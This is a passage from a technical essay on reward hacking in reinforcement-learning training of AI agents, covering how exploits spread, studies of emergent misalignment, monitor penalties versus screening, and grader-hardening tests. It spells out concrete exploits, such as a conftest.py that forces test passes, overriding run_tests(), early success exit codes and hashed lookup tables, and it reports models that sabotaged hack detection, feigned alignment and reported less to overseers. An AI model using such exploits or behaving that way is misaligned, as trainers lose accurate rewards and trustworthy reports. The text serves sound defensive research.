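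A trainer has one advantage over a contest organiser, because training spreads attempts over many tasks. Avalon-M1 trained on 30,509 tasks, mostly in groups of 16 attempts, and visited many of them only a few times. A policy therefore has far more chances to learn what a shared grader accepts than to learn the answers to any one task, so a weakness in the grader matters more than a leaked answer. The Ladder is probably more useful for the trainer's own decisions, such as choosing among saved versions of a model by their score on the same hidden evaluation.

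### From one success to a habit

If only one of $n$ attempts succeeds, its normalized advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$. In a group of 16 this is 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. The optimizer therefore most strongly reinforces rare successes on difficult tasks, where an exploit may be the only thing that works.

*Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, shows how quickly a rare exploit can spread. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on LeetCode programming problems. A function named `run_tests()` graded the solutions, but a solution could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt named the function but did not explain the loophole.

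Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its responses. At that rate, about one in 70 groups of 16 responses would contain such an attempt. In every run, cheating had become more common than correct solutions after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the model cheated on 79% of evaluation problems, and in another 14% it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct. The evaluation used different function names, so the model had learned more than one particular function name.

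#### Whether cheating changes other behaviour

A policy that learns to cheat may also change in ways unrelated to the grader. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about some exploits, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on coding environments that they knew were vulnerable, taken from Anthropic's own training. One exploit ended the program with the exit code for success before any tests ran.

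After the model learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it tried to sabotage the detection of reward hacking 12% of the time. None of this was part of its task. Closing the loopholes prevented this misalignment, and more varied safety training reduced it. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, lowered misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on how the model interprets its cheating.

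The researchers had told the model about the exploits, so the experiment shows what can happen once a policy cheats, but not how often a policy would discover an exploit by itself.

Later studies have reproduced the result only in part. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, again with hints about the exploits. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The misalignment evaluations included one scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Inoculation prompting worked here too.

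They also tried to change the model's view of cheating beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked, but it learned to cheat faster and ended up more misaligned. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The model's stated views would therefore have misled a trainer who relied on them to predict the documents' effect.

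In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found a weaker effect in open models of several sizes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes those models as cheating consistently but becoming misaligned inconsistently. In a discussion of their work, the researchers agreed that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about inoculation prompting.

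There is also evidence that training a model to cheat in one way can make it cheat in others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to game code raised its rate of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some exploits became more likely to use exploits they hadn't been trained on, whether or not they were asked to, but Qwen models did so only when asked.

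It is well established that training can make a rare exploit common. Whether this leads to serious misalignment depends on the model and the set-up.

#### Telling the policy that cheating is allowed

Results are mixed on whether inoculation prompting also stops the cheating itself after training. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models cheated almost every time while the training prompt described the loophole, and almost never after the description was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs kept little of the cheating and others kept nearly all of it. The prompt that protected best also described the loophole, and it reduced programming performance the most.

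This limits how well the method can replace a boundary. A trainer who can describe the loophole precisely could usually close it instead, and a trainer who doesn't know the loophole has to rely on a general prompt, which seems to protect less well.

Another option is to lower the rate of cheating before reinforcement learning starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) found a tendency to cheat in early experiments, made training examples from those cases and added them to an earlier training stage. This makes a first successful cheat less likely, but if one occurs, the optimizer will reinforce it like any other success.

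### What a trainer can undo

An operating system has to decide whether to allow an access before it happens, because it cannot take back a secret that a program has already read. A trainer has more time, because a wrong reward does not affect the policy until the next weight update. Before then, the trainer can regrade the work, for example from the evidence that SplitBench stores for every case, or drop the episode.

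Even after an update, the trainer can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Unlike a human attacker, who can't be made to forget a vulnerability, the policy then loses whatever it learned since that copy was saved, including the exploit.

Going back wastes a lot of computation, though. In the AppWorld run in *Explore More, Drift Less*, a training step took 1,680 seconds on 64 processors, so going back 20 steps would waste more than nine hours, or about 600 processor-hours. The trainer also has to find out when the exploit first earned a reward. Zarov and colleagues audited their training logs every one to three days, so many updates could happen before anyone noticed a problem.

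Restoring a checkpoint resets only the weights. Anything an agent has sent to an outside service remains there, and the policy may find the loophole again if it stays open. Restoring whenever someone notices an exploit also has a selection effect, because the surviving versions either don't cheat or cheat in ways nobody has noticed.

#### Penalties and screening

When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, the trainer can take the reward away or discard the attempt. *Steering RL Training* compares these two methods, "penalty" and "screening", in the LeetCode environment, with three training runs for each combination of method and monitor. The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged exploit earned about as much as an honest failure.

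The argument about crashed graders suggests that penalties should work better. Suppose that cheating earns a reward of 1, that the monitor catches a share $c$ of the cheating attempts, and that $m$ is the mean reward of the attempts that count. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the average push towards cheating is

$$\text{screening: } (1-c)(1-m), \qquad\qquad \text{penalty: } (1-c)(1-m) - c\,m = 1-c-m.$$

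With screening, the push is positive unless the monitor catches all the cheating, because only the missed cases count. With the penalty, the push becomes negative once $c$ exceeds $1-m$. If the monitor catches 90% of the cheating and the mean reward is 0.2, the push is +0.08 with screening and −0.10 with the penalty.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. With a monitor that was always right, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The remaining cheating under screening may come from attempts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. The monitor didn't flag these, so training could still reinforce replacing the test function.

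The gap was wider with realistic monitors. One, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), was right about 80% of the time during training. The model learned to cheat in one of three runs with screening and in none with the penalty. The other monitor, a language-model judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. It still gave some protection as a penalty, but the model learned to cheat in two of three runs with screening. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. These numbers are small, and results varied a lot between runs with the same settings.

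The exception among the penalty runs used a monitor that the researchers had made wrong 10% of the time. Enough cheating got past it to keep the average reward for cheating above the overall mean, which happens when $1-c-m$ is positive. A larger penalty would help. *iCoder-27B* goes further than cancelling the reward. It gives a detected exploit 0 and code that doesn't compile 0.05, so a detected exploit ranks below every honest outcome.

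Penalties also do more damage than screening when the monitor wrongly flags honest work. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3% more problems than models trained with penalties. In the iCoder project, one check rejected any solution that passed part of the computation to an existing library. Some tasks allowed this, so valid programs with real speed improvements got no reward until the check applied only to tasks that forbade it.

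Screening can also fail by removing too much. In one run with the probe, screening eventually removed more than half of the attempts, and most of the attempts left in each update were cheating that the probe had missed.

The policy may also learn to avoid the monitor. In the runs where the policy learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one of these runs, responses became much longer, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long responses. The researchers had too few runs to establish that the policy was evading the monitor, but a designer should expect it to. Once a monitor's output changes the reward, the monitor belongs to the TCB, because training rewards the policy for exploiting the monitor's mistakes as well as the grader's.

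## Testing whether the boundary holds

If a policy can learn to get around a monitor, it can learn to get around any weak part of the grading, so the trainer should look for weak parts before the policy finds them. Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor is that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. People rarely examine graders that thoroughly. Tests range from a scripted attempt that takes seconds to a campaign in which a strong model attacks every task. It makes sense to run the quick scripted tests first, because otherwise the strong model uses its attempts on faults that submitting an empty file would have revealed.

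### Attempts with a known score

The first tests of the slicing task need no language model. The trainer submits an untouched workspace, an empty source file, an interpreter that returns `"ace"` for every expression, and a workspace with an extra file that makes the test runner always report a pass. All of these should score about zero, and the task's reference solution should get the full reward.

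Partial credit can easily break the first rule. Suppose the reward is the share of 20 tests passed, where 12 check old features such as ordinary indexing and eight check slicing. An agent that leaves the interpreter unchanged earns 0.6. An agent that passes four slicing tests but breaks six old features earns 0.5, so training would favour doing nothing. Zarov and colleagues list "constant-answer floors" among the reward hacks in Avalon-M1's environments. One fix is to give credit for slicing only if all the old tests still pass.

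The extra file is a realistic attack. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line `conftest.py` that passes almost every task in SWE-bench. The test program pytest automatically loads any file with that name. SWE-bench restores the official test files before grading but leaves other files the agent added, so the extra file can change each test's reported result to a pass. The paper also gives benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups, the last of which covers simple attacks to try before release.

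Houlamy and colleagues used tests of this kind to decide which SplitBench conversions to admit. They aimed the plausible wrong solutions at the places where the new grader differed most from the old one. The prepared attacks, which averaged between two and three per task, fooled the original graders 230 times out of 429 (54%). They never fooled the SplitBench graders, since this was a condition of admission.

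A grader that rejects everything would pass all the negative tests, so the honest solutions matter just as much. In Zeng and colleagues' method, one model attacks a grader and another repairs it, for up to 15 rounds. They normally check each repair by reviewing the change, replaying known honest solutions, and having an agent solve the task afresh without seeing the reference. With these checks, Claude Opus 5 solved Terminal-Bench tasks honestly in 91.2% of attempts after the repairs, compared with 93.1% under the original graders. Without the checks, the figure fell to 71.2%.

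Testing a repaired grader against one reference solution isn't enough. In a task that asks for a command-line image classifier, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions. An agent solving the task from scratch then wrote a valid program that needed a file the grader didn't transfer after the repair. In training, the grader would have given this legitimate approach a zero, and the policy would have learned to avoid it.

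### What model checking proves

Scripted attempts cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Model checking covers every case, but only in a simplified description of the system.

Zheng and colleagues wrote such a description for BenchShield in TLA+, a language that represents a system as states and the steps between them. A state records the current stage of the episode and what has happened so far, such as which protected files the agent has seen, what crossed the handoff and where the reward came from. A state is bad if it breaks one of the six structural conditions. A program called TLC then visits every state that the model can reach. If $\text{Reach}(C)$ is the set of reachable states under configuration $C$, TLC checks that

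$$\text{Reach}(C) \cap \text{Bad} = \varnothing.$$

A model in which the agent can do nothing would also satisfy this formula, so a second check requires that at least one honest path stays open. A third check runs TLC on unsafe configurations, where it should find a sequence of steps that ends in a bad state. In the slicing task with a writable test runner, for example, the agent could replace the runner before the grader starts it. These precautions match those for the scripted attempts, where the reference solution has to pass and the known attacks have to fail.

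TLC's result is a proof about the model, which contains no real files, permissions or network rules. If the configuration makes the test directory read-only but the container allows writing, the result is still correct for the model but doesn't apply to that container. Someone has to check separately that the container matches the configuration, which is why BenchShield also collects evidence from the running system. The seL4 proof went further because it covered the kernel's C code.

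Even when the configuration matches, protection in practice falls short of the model. In the model, a separate grading environment completely blocks leaks of hidden data, undeclared inputs and forged scores. Against exploits that agents had used, the same measure closed these routes in at most 95% of the affected task packages. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to details the model leaves out. For example, it treats a submitted file as a single unit, so it cannot represent an interpreter with an attack hidden in its source. It also does not count an answer published on the public web as a leak.

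Model checking is still useful for deciding where to put the boundaries, because a design mistake would affect every task. But it can't replace examining the tasks themselves.

### Scanning the task files

BenchJack, the auditor that Wang and colleagues built, takes a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark produces a score and where the grader handles data from the agent being evaluated. Next it searches for eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents. Finally it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only information and actions that a model under evaluation would have. The last stage matters because a high score without any solved tasks is easier to verify than a list of suspected flaws.

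The audit of ten benchmarks found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each. An extended version of BenchJack also repairs the flaws it finds and then attacks the benchmark again. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this lowered the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer find any exploitable tasks in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Houlamy and colleagues note that exploits still worked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench after a round of patching, because problems such as a shared environment require a redesign.

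Zheng and colleagues compared BenchJack with BenchShield's scan on tasks whose exploits people had already identified. Each scanner read the same files five times with the same model, and the table combines the five readings.

| Benchmark | Complete exploit chains found, BenchJack | Complete exploit chains found, BenchShield | Actual channel named, BenchJack | Actual channel named, BenchShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
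| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

BenchShield also cost less, at about $2 per task compared with $2 to $6 for BenchJack. But the comparison favours BenchShield, because Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's exploit construction and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories. The ClawsBench figures for complete chains are weak evidence about either scanner, because all twelve ClawsBench tasks are variants of one environment.

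For a trainer, the scanners' absolute detection rates matter more than their ranking. On Terminal-Bench 3, the better scanner identified the actual channel less than half the time, even after five readings. A single reading found 66% of the complete chains on average. Agents had already found these exploits, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a task is safe.

#### Detecting cheating from the transcript

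The earlier accuracy figures for run-time detectors, 96% for BenchShield and 36% for a language model without infrastructure evidence, also need to be compared with some care because they come from different sets of runs. Counting the 18 runs on which BenchShield gave no verdict as errors would lower its accuracy to 84%. Another 34 of its runs were reference solutions on safe tasks, which are probably the easiest to classify.

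The transcript detector flagged 62.5% of the honest runs but only 35% of the cheating ones. Better evidence from the infrastructure very likely helps, but the 60-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Attacks by a capable model

Unlike scanners, which read the files, an attacking agent can try out exploits. In one audit, Zeng and colleagues told three models to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them and without seeing the graders. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

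The harder test is to give the attacker the grading code, because a policy may in effect learn what that code accepts. Houlamy and colleagues ran this test on all 180 converted tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the attacker. It had one attempt per task with a description of SplitBench's design, and another with the adapter and the Oracle's code as well. It never had the hidden data, and it was told that an honest solution would count as a failed attack.

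| Outcome | Description only | Grading code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed because of an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
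| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

With the grading code, 42 attempts passed. Most satisfied tests that were too loose. In the three faked implementations, the candidate's code took over the adapter and supplied acceptable values by other means. The conversion error was the chess answer in a code comment. Two agents independently classified each pass and agreed on all but one.

The zero in the last row is the result that matters for SplitBench's design, but a trainer should look at the 42, because the optimizer reinforces an undeserved reward whatever its cause. For this attacker, the success rate $s$ in the slope formula is therefore about 25%, not zero.

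#### What the attacker was not allowed to try

The attacker had instructions to leave the relay and the proxy alone, and not to escape its container, attack the host, send data to outside services, or escalate its privileges. Despite these limits and the model's special access for defensive security work, its safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, usually before the attacker had built anything. The campaign therefore doesn't test the routes that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, when they broke out through a package mirror. The ban on escalating privileges matters less, since SplitBench already assumes the agent controls its container.

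The safeguards intervened even more often when the researchers tried the same attacks on the original graders, stopping 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 (74%) passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it regraded the files. The original graders look much weaker, but with so many attempts missing, 74% is not a reliable estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

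#### A hardened grader that still lost

Zeng and colleagues' results were less reassuring. After their repairs, Claude Opus 5 with the grader's code still got through in 63.1% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench, 74.2% on SETA and 81.1% on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Given three attempts per task, it got through at least once on 71.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

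More rounds helped, but less and less. The first two lowered the Terminal-Bench rate from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the last five only from 67.0% to 63.1%. The Astropy task shows why repairs take so many rounds. After the fixer added official tests, the attacker replaced the function that compared results. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, which the attacker found through the call stack and overwrote. Later, the attacker made up answers, skipped tests or ended the program early. The final version resisted all three attempts by Claude Opus 5, while a version repaired only once, after a batch of attacks on the unrepaired grader, failed against all three.

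The outside judge is a plausible reason for the difference between the 63% and SplitBench's 25%, because Zeng and colleagues compute the verdict where the agent's code runs. But the studies also used different attackers and tasks, and only SplitBench's figure leaves out attempts that safeguards stopped. Settling the question would require testing both setups with the same attacker and tasks.

The repairs cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in recorded model use, so a trainer has little reason to skip them, even if they leave many tasks exploitable.

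### How much a clean result is worth

Nobody found a flaw in SplitBench itself in 307 completed attempts (139 plus 168). Suppose that each attempt had the same chance $p$ of finding one and that the attempts were independent. The largest $p$ that would still produce no finds at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{307} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.0097.$$

This gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per attempt. For the 168 attempts with the grading code, which match the threat model better, the bound is about 1.8%.

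The attempts were not independent, though. One model made all of them with nearly the same instructions, and most tasks appear twice. Every attempt also ran against the same SplitBench code, so if this model tends to overlook a certain flaw, it probably missed it all 307 times. If the campaign amounted to only 30 different lines of attack, the bound would be about 10%. No such bound covers the forbidden routes, since nobody tried them.

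Even the 1% bound allows for flaws that would matter in training. If an attacker finds a flaw once in 10,000 attempts, a campaign of 307 attempts would miss it 97% of the time. A policy that searched as hard as the attacker in every episode would find it about ten times in a training run of 100,000 episodes, and the optimizer would reinforce each success. A policy that tampered in only one episode per thousand would have about a 1% chance of finding it. But the tampering rate can rise during training, for example if the policy has already been rewarded for an easier exploit.

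To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a trainer would need about 30,000 independent attempts without finding a flaw, roughly a hundred times the SplitBench campaign. Varying the models, prompts and starting points would probably help more than repeating the same attack. Planting a few flaws and counting how many the attacker finds would also help, because a failed search means little if the attacker's skill is unknown. The SplitBench campaign provided some unplanned evidence of this kind when it exposed two conversion errors that the reviewing agents had approved.

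A short search for exploits can be misleading. Zeng and colleagues' repair loop can stop and label a task "robust" after a weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench) fails three times to exploit the repaired grader, but stronger attackers then exploited most of the finished tasks.

### Auditing while the policy trains

Tests before training use a stand-in for the policy. Once training starts, the trainer can look for exploits in the policy's own episodes. Zarov and colleagues audited the Avalon-M1 run this way every one to three days and repaired the environments as they went. The exploits they list include the leaks and copied fixes described earlier, as well as lookup tables and delegation in tasks that required building a program from scratch.

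An exploit can spread widely between rounds. At 1,680 seconds per training step, as in the AppWorld run described earlier, three days is about 154 steps. In the LeetCode experiment, cheating became more common than correct solutions within 100 steps. Steps in Avalon-M1 may well have taken longer, since some of its episodes lasted more than five hours, but the comparison suggests setting the interval in training steps rather than days.

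The size of the sample matters too. The audit that found agents downloading fixes from GitHub covered 66 sessions, and 24 of them contained the exploit, so it was hard to miss. An exploit used in 1% of sessions would be absent from about half of all random samples that size:

$$(1-0.01)^{66} \approx 0.52.$$

A trainer can do better by choosing which episodes to read. Rare successes on difficult tasks should come first because they get the strongest reinforcement. The log needs to come from outside the sandbox, as it did in Avalon-M1, so that an agent can't edit it.

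The agents' own reports are not a reliable substitute. In separate safety tests, Avalon-M1's agents almost never took harmful actions themselves. But in two of three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, they reported less to human overseers as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test the explanation. The scenarios did not involve reward hacking, but a trainer who hopes agents will report a broken grader should measure whether they still do so late in the run.

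Every repair during training changes the grader, so the scripted attempts and the honest solutions have to run again before the next update uses the repaired grader. When Zeng and colleagues ran their experiment without checking the repairs, two rounds lowered the honest success rate from 94.4% to 74.8%. They suggest continuing the attacks and repairs while the policy trains, so that the grader improves along with it, but they have not yet tried this. The policy's latest checkpoint would be an obvious attacker to include, since it has already learned something about what the grader accepts.

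## Wrong rewards that cross no boundary

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. When Houlamy and colleagues attacked their converted tasks, one agent passed this test by writing every number below ten million. The agent wrote only to a file it was supposed to write to, and the grader applied its rule correctly. Most of the attacks that got past SplitBench exploited weak tests like this one.

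A reference monitor enforces a stated policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people wanted. For file access, the two are often close, because "the agent may not write the reward file" is nearly what the designer means. A grader's acceptance conditions are a much rougher estimate of what the designer wants. For example, the slicing test checks for the result `"ace"`, which nobody needs in itself. The test's author chose that expression because an interpreter that handles it probably handles other slices too.

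Let $A$ be the set of candidates that the grader accepts and $W$ the set that do the intended task. Perfect isolation ensures that a candidate passes only if it belongs to $A$, but candidates in $A$ and not in $W$ still earn undeserved rewards. Even if the two sets were identical, one agent could work out an answer and another could copy it, and both would submit the same file.

Semantic adequacy, whether an accepted result means that somebody did the intended task, covers both problems. Zheng and colleagues treat it differently from their six structural conditions. A program can detect when a run breaks a structural condition, for example because the agent has seen a protected file, but no recorded event settles whether a result means what the task's author intended. BenchShield therefore records semantic adequacy as an obligation. The task's author writes a question for a reviewer, and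 the question stays attached to the result until somebody answers it.

BenchShield probably could not enforce semantic adequacy. Doing so would require a component that can determine whether an agent did the task, and anyone who had one would use it as the grader.

### Correct answers from leaked labels

The telecom task shows why judging only the finished work may not be enough. One agent worked out the groups from the billing records, and another copied them from a public repository. The copied file rightly passed all ten tests of its structure and accuracy, because the groups were correct. A better test of the file wouldn't help, since nothing in the file shows where the groups came from.

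BenchShield's task description allows the agent to read the records and use the network, but forbids using the labels, including the published copy. It also includes this question for the reviewer: "Were the clusters inferred from the records, not copied from published labels?"

This case is partly an ordinary access failure, because a network rule blocking that one repository would have stopped the download. But to block every copy, the designer would have to know where each one is. On an open network, someone has to judge whether a page is a leak, because the same page can be legitimate evidence in one task and an answer key in another.

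A policy that remembers the answers from its earlier training doesn't need to download them. Zarov and colleagues suspected this in a cricket-betting environment of the Avalon-M1 training run. The agents won 61.8% of their bets, while a well-calibrated market would have implied 57.5%. That is consistent with the model remembering the results of old matches, though better betting could also explain some of the difference. In a simulator for catastrophe insurance, the team altered the historical storms so that agents couldn't recognise the season. They changed the task because no file or connection carried the leak.

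### Expected values without the requested code

SplitBench keeps the expected answers away from the candidate, but its adapter has to load the candidate's code in order to run it. That code then shares a process with the adapter. In three of the attacks by Houlamy and colleagues, the candidate used this position to return acceptable values without the implementation that the task asked for:

- One task asked for rolling-window statistics in a data library called narwhals. The candidate passed the test's calls to pandas, another library that already computes them.
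- Another asked for a library to reject header values that contain line breaks. The candidate left the library unfixed and replaced a function in the adapter with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection.
- In a task about network streams, the candidate prevented the tests from running and wrote the report itself.

The last candidate needed no hidden data, because anyone who had read the task and the Oracle's code could work out which outcome each test expected, such as an error or a blocked call. In the formula for a forger's chance of passing, $g_k$ is 1 for every such test, however many there are.

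The original graders rejected all three candidates, but only because the attackers had written them for SplitBench's adapter. Houlamy and colleagues think the original graders are easier to take over. They also doubt that keeping the adapters secret would do more than slow an attacker down. They conclude that rejecting such candidates requires stricter acceptance conditions.

Those attackers had instructions to cheat. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found milder cheating in agents doing an ordinary programming job. They asked two commercial coding agents to take a data table written in one web framework and rebuild it in another as a reusable library. A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the 222 tests ran against a demo page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests while it worked and see which ones passed, but could not read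 the test code.

Agents used the tests in 11 of those 12 runs and scored 221 or 222 every time. But in seven of the 11, the demo page contained its own version of at least one major feature, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which scored between 148 and 189.

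Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were sound and the agents did produce the tested behaviour. The name matters little for training, because an optimizer given these scores would reinforce a run with an unused or missing library about as strongly as a run that got the same score with a working library, and more strongly than a run with a real but incomplete one. The study had only three runs for each agent in each condition, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

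They confirmed the result by replacing a library function with one that does nothing and rerunning the tests, a check that trainers could also use. In one run of GPT-5.5, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the passes did not depend on the library's code. In a run of Claude Opus 4.7 that had earned the same score, 12 of the 29 failed. For the slicing task, the trainer could disable the function that evaluates slices and require the tests to fail. A policy trained against this check might learn to route its shortcut through that function, so the check works best before policies have trained against it.

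### A lookup table that survived altered tests

In an Avalon-M1 environment, agents had to write a C compiler from scratch. The sandbox contained the visible test programs and `gcc`, a standard compiler that the build needed for assembling and linking. An agent could find out what any visible program should print by compiling it with `gcc`.

Zarov and colleagues had expected agents to store those outputs in a table. The environment also graded each compiler on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent built a table that worked on these copies too. It removed the comments and spaces from each program, replaced every name with a placeholder, and stored the correct output under a hash of what remained. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

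Write $f$ for the agent's simplification and $g$ for the environment's alteration. The table still finds the stored output for a program $x$ whenever

$$f(g(x)) = f(x).$$

Here $f$ removed exactly the details that $g$ changed. Zarov and colleagues then made stronger alterations, writing constants in a different form and adding unnecessary parentheses and empty statements. The share of programs that the table missed rose from 0% to 98.6%.

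That result applies to a table built before the change. A policy that trained against the new alterations could extend $f$ to remove parentheses and empty statements as well, and could extend it again after each later alteration. The team considers generating new programs for each build to be the complete fix, because a table can't hold the output of a program that didn't exist when the agent built the table.

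The same trick has appeared in a benchmark. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests of single features and held back tests that combine them. On the C compiler task, one agent submitted a 2,900-line table that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back tests. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back tests. The search program managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the table. No training took place, but an optimizer given only the visible score would also have favored the table.

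Deliberate tricks like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent wrote software whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the tests that combined features. Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since an honest programmer can also produce an incomplete database. But a trainer who rewarded only the visible tests would still give this database the full reward.

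### Credit for a constant answer

An agent may not even need a table if most tests have the same answer. In another Avalon-M1 environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, which has to compile small programs called shaders. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the shader was faulty and should be rejected. Some agents wrote a driver that rejected every shader. Rejecting every shader accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

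In a similar environment for running WebAssembly, a compact program format used by web browsers, printing `error` for every input earned three quarters of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly the score for that answer.

Suppose the reward is the share of correct answers. Always answering "fail" earns 0.93. An honest driver that rejects 90% of the faulty shaders and accepts 80% of the valid ones earns

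$$0.93 \times 0.90 + 0.07 \times 0.80 \approx 0.89.$$

Training would therefore prefer the driver that can't compile anything.

Youden's $J$, a measure that corrects for this, gives the two kinds of test equal weight:

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} - 1.$$

In this example, the true-positive rate is the share of valid shaders that the driver accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of faulty ones that it rejects. A driver that always answers "fail" scores $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and the honest driver scores $0.80 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.70$.

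Multiplying the two rates, as one cryptography environment did, gives a constant answer nothing, because one of the rates is 0, but it still rewards random guessing. A driver that accepts each shader at random with probability $p$ earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0.25 for a coin flip. Its $J$ would be $p + (1-p) - 1 = 0$ for every $p$. Zarov and colleagues simulated a coin-flipping agent in the cryptography environment, and it would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly complete reference implementation.

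| Strategy | Share correct | Product of the rates | Youden's $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest driver | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Perfect driver | 1 | 1 | 1 |

$J$ is noisy when one kind of test is scarce. With 100 tests, only seven shaders would be valid, and the verdict on each would change $J$ by 0.14. A coin flipper's $J$ would average 0 but often land 0.2 above or below it. It is better to keep the negative values, because if the trainer replaced them with 0, only the lucky guesses would count and guessing would earn about 0.08 on average.

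In a chemistry environment, agents proposed substances that could be combined to make a given product, and each proposal's score was its similarity to the true ingredients. A product resembles its own ingredients, so an agent that gave the product itself as its answer scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

For scores of this kind, Zarov and colleagues recommend setting the zero point at the score a trivial strategy gets. This isn't enough for training methods that compare each attempt with its group's mean, because subtracting 0.67 from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so repeating the product would still score higher than an honest mistake. The trainer would also have to raise negative scores to zero, which makes the two equal, or give no credit for repeating the input.

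### Security repairs and task repairs

Some of these wrong rewards have remedies that a security engineer would recognise, namely keeping a secret or enforcing a rule that a program can check.

Fresh secret inputs are the clearest example. For the slicing task, the trusted side could generate random strings and slice bounds for every attempt and compute the answers with its own interpreter. A special rule for `"abcdef"[::2]` would then be useless. However, the trusted interpreter would become part of the TCB, because if it had an error, the trusted side would reward a candidate with the same error.

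Checks on the source and the build can enforce part of what the author intended. Several Avalon-M1 environments required agents to write a program from scratch in a particular language. One agent's "Rust" database server only started a Python server, and another agent copied and renamed a Markdown library that came with Go. Zarov and colleagues decided not to rely on a run-time sandbox, because it would restrict only what a program does, not what it contains.

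Their build for Rust programs therefore applies several rules before anything runs:

1. The compiler rejects code marked `unsafe`, which could otherwise start another program directly and leave no trace for the next check.
2. The finished program may not import any function that starts other programs.
3. It may link only to its own freshly built code and an approved set of libraries.
4. The build runs without a network connection, and the image contains no Python.

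A trainer would need both fresh inputs and build checks, because they stop different tricks. A lookup table is ordinary Rust code, so it would pass all four rules. In the compiler environment, one agent's compiler produced programs that called `gcc`. Fresh test programs would not have exposed this, because `gcc` gives the right result for those too.

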